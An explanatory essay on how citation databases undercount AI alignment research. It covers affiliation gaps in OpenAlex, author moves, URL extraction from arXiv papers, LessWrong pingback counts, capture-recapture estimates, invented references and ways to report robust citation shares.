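Affiliations are missing from OpenAlex often enough to matter for every group. Borrego and Urbano cite Zhang and colleagues (2024), who found that more than 60% of records had incomplete institutional data. Zhang and colleagues studied journal articles of all ages, and the problem was worst for older publications and for the social sciences and humanities.

Institution data can be much more complete for newer articles. *AI-Assisted Writing Is Growing Fastest Among Less Established Scientists in Non-English-Speaking Countries* (2025) uses about two million biomedical articles accepted between 2021 and 2024, and OpenAlex lacked an institution for only 2.8% of the first authors. Applying the 60% figure to recent alignment papers without checking would be wrong.

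But recent records aren't always complete either. Jahn (2025), in *Decreasing affiliation metadata coverage in OpenAlex*, examined more than 13 million articles from 25 publishers. In a September 2025 copy of OpenAlex, 95% of articles published in 2023 had institutional data, compared with 61% of those published in 2025. In a new version released that November, the figures fell to 84% and 54%. The figure for Elsevier's 2025 articles was only 6.3%, while the number of Wiley articles with institutional data stayed stable.

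Jahn attributes the decline partly to publishers that don't send affiliations to Crossref and partly to likely technical problems at OpenAlex. When Jahn checked 500 of the affected Elsevier articles in December 2025, about a quarter had regained their affiliations. Someone who compared institutions in November could therefore have got a different result a month later, even if nobody had published anything new.

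Missing affiliations can hide any group. Suppose academic, lab and independent authors each wrote 100 equally cited papers. The independent authors list no institution, and the database loses the affiliations of 50 academic papers and 20 lab papers. An analyst who uses only papers with a known institution would see 50 academic papers, 80 lab papers and no independent ones, and conclude that labs lead with 62% of the papers. If the losses were reversed, academics would lead by the same margin.

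An analyst who assumed that every blank affiliation meant an independent author would make the opposite mistake and exaggerate independent authors' influence. The analyst would attribute 170 papers to them, or 57% of the total, instead of a third.

OpenAlex can also add false affiliations. Borrego and Urbano describe a record that combined the author's real institution with organisations from the funding section and an apparently unrelated South Korean pharmaceutical company. Borrego's profile lists eight incorrect past institutions, and Urbano's lists 11. Confusing funders with employers could be a particular problem in alignment research, where many people work on grants. The conference study found that 120 safety papers credited Open Philanthropy, a major funder. If a database recorded such a credit as an affiliation, an independent author could appear to work for the funder.

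The errors may not change the rankings of large institutions much. *Comparison of OpenAlex and Scopus coverage of German institutions' publications* found very similar rankings in the two databases for the 200 German institutions with the most publications in Scopus, despite the links missing from OpenAlex. But a small alignment nonprofit with 20 papers could have half of them missing from its record because of one misspelt name.

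### Authors who change groups

These comparisons all assume that authors fall into stable groups, but many forum authors later join labs or publish papers. Rohin Shah was among the most prolific authors on value alignment in the 2022 data, and Arb Research lists a major paper led by Shah among Google DeepMind's outputs for 2025. Evan Hubinger, third in the tool alignment cluster, now works at Anthropic. When forum authors turn their earlier ideas into papers, they can recover some of the recognition their posts didn't get in databases.

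When an author moves to a lab, it also becomes less clear which group is undercounted if a database omits forum posts. Suppose an independent author receives 200 citations for forum posts, joins a lab, and then receives 800 for papers. A database that omits the posts records only the 800. If the analyst uses the author's affiliation at the time of each work, as ETO does, independent authors are undercounted by 200. If the analyst uses the author's current employer, the lab is credited with 800 citations instead of 1,000.

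Sorting authors by their current employer could make the labs' losses look larger and independent authors' losses look smaller, because posts by independent authors who later joined a lab would be counted as the lab's. It would also make independent authors seem less influential than they were, since the most successful ones are probably the most likely to get job offers. Using each author's affiliation at the time of publication avoids this, but requires accurate affiliations for old posts, many of which list only a username.

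## How could the missing work be counted?

Analysts who want fairer shares can search the partial records that databases keep of unindexed works, extract citations from the text of papers, count links on the forums, or compile their own list of the field's work. These methods recover different citations, and each favours some authors over others.

### Searching reference-only entries

Ordinary citation totals leave out reference-only entries, so Clarivate's *Citation Reports*, a help page for Web of Science, recommends a separate cited reference search. Clarivate says this search covers more than a billion references, including references to works that Web of Science doesn't index.

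University of Alabama Libraries' *Finding Citations to Non-indexed Resources in Web of Science* (2021) tests the search on RDKit, a chemistry toolkit that had no formal publication. References to it appeared under 51 variants in the author field, 15 in the title field and seven in the field for the name of the work. Together these variants led to 200 citations, of which a search of the author field alone would have found 160.

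RDKit is an unusually easy name to search for. One of the most discussed LessWrong posts of 2022 is called "Simulators", and a search for that title would return a great many unrelated works. The method therefore favours works with distinctive names, and an analyst can only search for works they already know about. Scopus has a further limit, because some of its entries are searchable only in certain fields, according to *What are Scopus secondary documents?*

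In both databases, the search recovers missing cited works but not missing citing works. It can therefore find citations to a theorist's posts in approved journals, but not those in arXiv papers or forum posts.

### Extracting web addresses from papers

Searching the full text of preprints should recover many more citations to forum posts, including posts that have no record in any citation database. Software can collect the web addresses in each paper, keep those that lead to a forum or a lab's website, and count how many papers link to each page.

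The obvious way to do this works badly. *URL Extraction from Scholarly Documents* (Obadage, Salsabil and colleagues, 2026) tested several extraction methods against 2,338 addresses that people had found by hand in 200 arXiv papers.

| Where the software looked | Real addresses found | Results that were correct |
|---|---|---|
| Visible text of the PDF | 24% | 53% |
| Structured text produced by GROBID | 29% | 69% |
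| LaTeX source (the authors' typesetting files) | 50% | 74% |
| PDF text and its clickable links | 81% | 60% |
| PDF text, clickable links and LaTeX source | 88% | 57% |

PDFs store clickable links in a separate layer, often behind a title or a few words, so a program that reads only the visible text misses them. An analyst who used such a program could conclude that papers cite forum posts only a quarter as often as they really do.

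The low percentages of correct results are less worrying for forum posts. Obadage and colleagues counted an address as wrong if part of it was missing, but every LessWrong address includes a code that identifies the post, so software could still recognise the post if the end of the address were cut off. The Alignment Forum uses the same codes, which makes it easy to combine links to the two sites.

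Computing time isn't much of an obstacle either. Obadage and colleagues extracted the text and links from 467,767 arXiv papers in about 26 hours of processor time, and released the URLs from roughly 360,000 papers published up to 2024. Somebody could search those URLs for links to forum posts without downloading any papers.

The method misses references that give no web address, and it counts links that aren't citations, such as a link to a company's product page. Analysts can also miss papers by relying on one format. *The Rise of Open Science* (2023) used only papers with LaTeX source, which were 88% of those on arXiv.

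A more serious bias arises if an analyst adds these links to the counts for posts but takes the counts for papers from an ordinary database. Citations to posts are then searched for thoroughly, while the database still misses citations to papers when it lacks the citing work's reference list. It would be fairer to process one set of citing papers and count all their references to both posts and papers.

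### Counting links between forum posts

Neither method recovers the citations that forum writers give one another, but LessWrong records links between its pages, called pingbacks. Raemon (2023), who works on the site, used these records to rank posts from 2022 in *2022 (and All Time) Posts by Pingback Count*. The ranking adds up the karma of the pages that link to each post, so links from popular pages count for more.

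An April Fools' Day essay about MIRI's pessimism ranked second with 73 links, ahead of "Simulators" with 127, because the pages linking to the essay had much more karma. Neel Nanda's post on grokking, which arXiv rejected twice, ranked seventh with 48 links.

Nine of the top 100 posts belong to the series on brain-like AI that arXiv rejected. Posts in a series usually link to each other, which probably raised their scores. One author commented that their own posts would probably all disappear from the list if self-links were excluded. Raemon thought self-links were still informative, because popular follow-up work suggests that the original post was valuable. That may be true, but an analyst who excludes self-citations for papers should also exclude self-links for posts.

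Another commenter suggested ranking posts with PageRank, Google's original method for ranking web pages, which gives more weight to links from pages that are well linked to. This would make it harder to gain influence through many links from obscure posts, but it could also increase the advantage of authors at the centre of the community.

Link counts recover many missing citing works, but Raemon's ranking covers only links to LessWrong posts, so a professor gets no credit for arXiv papers that forum users often discuss. The site could also count links to outside papers, which would restore citations to academic and lab authors. Even then, it would be a mistake to add links and formal citations one for one, because a link takes seconds to add and the two have no common unit, just as posts and papers don't.

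### Building a corpus for the field

Analysts also have to decide which works belong to the field. *I had Claude read every AI safety paper since 2020* shows that compiling a large list has become easy, and that the result depends strongly on the starting point.

The database's creator, Corm, was a former quantitative trader new to AI safety. Corm got the 350 or so starting papers by asking Claude to find safety papers and existing reading lists. Claude then kept about 3,000 of the roughly 8,000 papers that cited at least three of the starting papers. The database's total of almost 4,000 presumably also includes the starting papers and later additions, since the site accepts submissions.

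Requiring three citations to the starting set makes sense, because many papers mention one famous safety paper in passing. A commenter on *What holds AI safety together?* pointed out that about 5,000 papers on Google Scholar cite "Concrete Problems in AI Safety". But the requirement also favours papers on the same subjects as the starting set.

Suppose an interpretability paper and a theory paper each cite 20 earlier safety works, and the starting set contains 20% of the works that interpretability researchers cite but only 5% of those that theorists cite. If each citation is an independent draw, the interpretability paper has a 79% chance of citing at least three starting papers, and the theory paper has a 7.5% chance. The fourfold difference in coverage becomes about a tenfold difference in the share of papers collected. Repeating the process from the enlarged set could widen the gap further.

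The method also works poorly for early papers, because a paper can't cite work that didn't exist yet. Corm suspects the database is missing papers from 2020 and 2021 in particular.

The method misses most posts because they usually have links instead of reference lists. The original search with Claude found a couple of posts, but Corm said there was no obvious systematic way to find the rest. Corm later published a first attempt at a separate collection of posts. The database also had nothing from Distill, although Distill's articles have formal references and DOIs.

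Even when the corpus includes a work, it may have a version that few people cite. Most of the articles on Anthropic's Transformer Circuits site have arXiv copies, according to Corm, but a former member of the team behind the site replied that those copies have almost no citations. People presumably cite the web versions. An analyst who took citation counts from the arXiv records would make some of the field's best-known interpretability research look almost unused.

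A classifier, such as the one in Kirchner and colleagues' *A descriptive, not prescriptive, overview of current AI Alignment Research*, can find papers that cite nothing in the starting set. However, it is trained on known alignment papers, so it is more likely to find work that uses similar language. Combining the two methods would reduce both biases, because the count would include papers with either familiar vocabulary or familiar references.

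### Estimating what every list misses

Comparing two incomplete lists can also provide an estimate of how much work is missing from both. Ecologists use this method, called *capture–recapture*, to estimate the size of animal populations.

Suppose that one list has 400 alignment works, another has 300, and 120 works are on both. The second list contains 120 of the first list's 400 works, or 30%. If it also contains 30% of all the works that exist, its 300 works imply a total of 1,000. The general formula, which *About the size of Google Scholar* (2014) calls the Lincoln–Petersen method, is:

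estimated total = (works on the first list × works on the second list) / works on both

The two lists contain 580 different works between them, so the estimate implies that another 420 are on neither.

Khabsa and Giles (2014), in *The Number of Scholarly Documents on the Public Web*, used this method to estimate how many English-language scholarly documents were online. They collected the works that Google Scholar and Microsoft's academic search engine each listed as citing 150 papers, and used the overlap to estimate that Microsoft had 41.8% of all such documents. Microsoft had about 47.8 million, so the estimated total was 114 million.

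They called this a lower bound because a document in one search engine is more likely than average to be in the other. In an invented example of this effect, the lists are the same size as before and the true total is 1,000 works, but both lists are more likely to include well-known works.

| Works | Total | On the first list | On the second list | On both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Well known | 400 | 280 | 240 | 168 |
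| Obscure | 600 | 120 | 60 | 12 |
| All | 1,000 | 400 | 300 | 180 |

The formula now gives 400 × 300 / 180, or about 667. It implies that only 147 works are missing from both lists, when the real number is 480.

The error can be large. *Google Scholar, Microsoft Academic, Scopus, Dimensions, Web of Science, and OpenCitations' COCI* (2020) compared the citations that six sources found for the same highly cited documents. Dimensions found 98% of the citations in COCI, a smaller open dataset, but at most 60% of the citations in all six sources combined. Capture–recapture with Dimensions and COCI would therefore suggest that Dimensions was almost complete, when it was missing at least 40% of the known citations.

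The estimate can also be too high. A list of papers and a list of posts will share few works because they cover different formats, and the small overlap would make the formula greatly overestimate the size of the field. Missed matches have a similar effect. If software missed 20 of the 120 shared works in the first example, the estimate would rise from 1,000 to 1,200.

For alignment posts, an analyst could take one list from the web addresses in arXiv papers and another from Arb Research's annual reviews, using the same years and definition of alignment for both. Well-known posts would be more likely to appear in both lists, so the resulting count would probably be a minimum.

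Capture–recapture can't estimate how much work was never released, because that work can't appear on either list. The estimate would be the same whether AI companies had ten unreleased studies or ten thousand.

### Is leaving out unreviewed work a useful filter?

Some people would argue that the databases' gaps do more good than harm. Peer review at least means that somebody outside the project has examined the work, and AI has made it much easier to produce papers that look like research. Citations from unreviewed papers can also be manipulated. In *Ban for authors submitting AI content 'welcome but unenforceable'* (2026), the research integrity specialist Anna Abalkina told Times Higher Education that people have increasingly submitted preprints partly to raise citation counts.

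Invented references are the best-documented part of the problem. In *LLM hallucinations in the wild*, Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026) checked 111 million references in arXiv, bioRxiv, SSRN (a server mainly for social science) and PubMed Central (an archive of biomedical journal articles). They searched for each title in Semantic Scholar, OpenAlex and Google Scholar, and measured how much the rate of untraceable titles had risen since before language models became common. They estimated that the four collections would gain 146,932 invented references in 2025.

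Invented references can also distort measures of citation concentration. Real researchers credited with invented titles on arXiv had, on average, 58% more citations than researchers named in comparable genuine references. The genuine references in the affected papers also tended to favour prominent authors, so deleting the invented ones wouldn't remove all the bias.

Invented references also make some of the repairs less reliable. Zhao and colleagues found that Google Scholar has a growing number of entries for works that don't exist, because several papers cite the same invented title. Anyone who counts reference-only entries now needs to check that the works are real.

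These are good reasons to check unreviewed work, but they don't show that its venue is a reliable guide to its quality. Invented references made up an estimated 0.27% of references in PubMed Central's peer-reviewed articles, slightly more than the 0.21% in bioRxiv's preprints. The rates were higher on arXiv (0.39%) and SSRN (1.91%), though these servers cover different subjects. Zhao and colleagues also checked the journal versions of 2,241 bioRxiv preprints that had contained untraceable references, and found that 85.3% of the invented references remained.

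Conferences close to machine learning have the same problem. *HalluCitation Matters* (Sakai, Kamigaito and Watanabe, 2026) found invented references in nearly 300 papers from three language-processing conferences in 2024 and 2025. More than 100 of these were main or "Findings" papers at EMNLP 2025. In computing education, *Testing Our Foundations* (2026) found three invented references in one conference's 2025 proceedings and 17 in its 2026 proceedings.

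Invented references are also quickly becoming more common in medicine. *Detecting Hallucinated and Suspicious Citations* (2026) describes a study in *The Lancet* that found an invented reference in one of every 2,828 biomedical papers in 2023 and one of every 277 in early 2026.

Reviewers who overlook a false reference may still catch a false result. Miura and Sakata cite research in which experts gave preprints and their published versions broadly similar ratings. This suggests that peer review doesn't change most papers much, but the research covered only preprints that passed review, so it can't be used to judge the quality of the others.

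A venue filter also removes some very important work. Khabsa and Giles point out that Web of Science doesn't index the paper that introduced PageRank, because it was a technical report.

Checking works individually would be fairer, but a tool that flags every reference it can't find in a database will also flag genuine citations to unindexed forum posts. Papers on alignment theory could then look suspicious because they cite work that databases miss.

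To settle the dispute, researchers could compare reviewed with unreviewed work using blind expert ratings, which would also help to weigh posts against papers. They could also check whether the main results hold up. The important figures would be how much poor work and how much good work the filter removes.

Suppose 150 of 500 reviewed works are good, compared with 100 of 1,000 unreviewed works. Keeping only the reviewed works would raise the proportion of good ones from 17% to 30%, but would lose 40% of the good work. This filter would be acceptable for choosing what to read but poor for comparing the influence of academic and independent authors, especially if independent authors wrote most of the 100 good works it removed.

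If reviewed and unreviewed work received about the same ratings, the filter would not be justified. If almost none of the unreviewed work were good, its absence from the databases would matter much less. Nobody seems to have run this test for alignment research.

### How to report the results

Until better data exist, analysts can show how much their results depend on these choices. They can start by stating how they built the corpus, including its starting list, search dates and definition of alignment, and by publishing the list of works so that others can find gaps.

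*What holds AI safety together?* illustrates why. Its 200 papers came from reading lists, forums and searches for prominent researchers, and universities were at the centre of the co-authorship network. Its authors published the list and asked for corrections. One commenter replied that MATS alone had contributed to about 185 papers, and that fellowship programmes, which borrow mentors from elsewhere, might make universities look more central. The authors agreed that they should compare the results with a larger corpus, and that fellows might list their graduate programmes as affiliations.

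The next step is to repeat the calculation under several rules for including works and crediting authors. The table uses invented numbers to show what an analyst might report for the labs' share of citations.

| Works included | Lead organisation gets all the credit | Authors share the credit |
|---|---|---|
| Conference papers | 36% | 48% |
| Conference papers and preprints | 35% | 45% |
| Papers, preprints, posts and lab web articles | 31% | 38% |

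The labs' share is between 31% and 48%, and the crediting rule affects it about as much as the choice of works does. An analyst who published only one figure could report that labs have nearly half of all citations (top right) or less than a third (bottom left).

Unpublished lab research needs separate bounds, because no corpus contains it. If it accounts for 0% to 20% of all influence on the field, the labs' total share could be from 31% to 58%. The 20% is an assumption, so the analyst should also report how large the unpublished share would have to be to change the conclusion. Labs would have more than half of all influence if unpublished research made up more than about 4% of the total under the rules most favourable to them, or about 28% under the least favourable. Readers could then judge whether that much influential research is likely to be unpublished.
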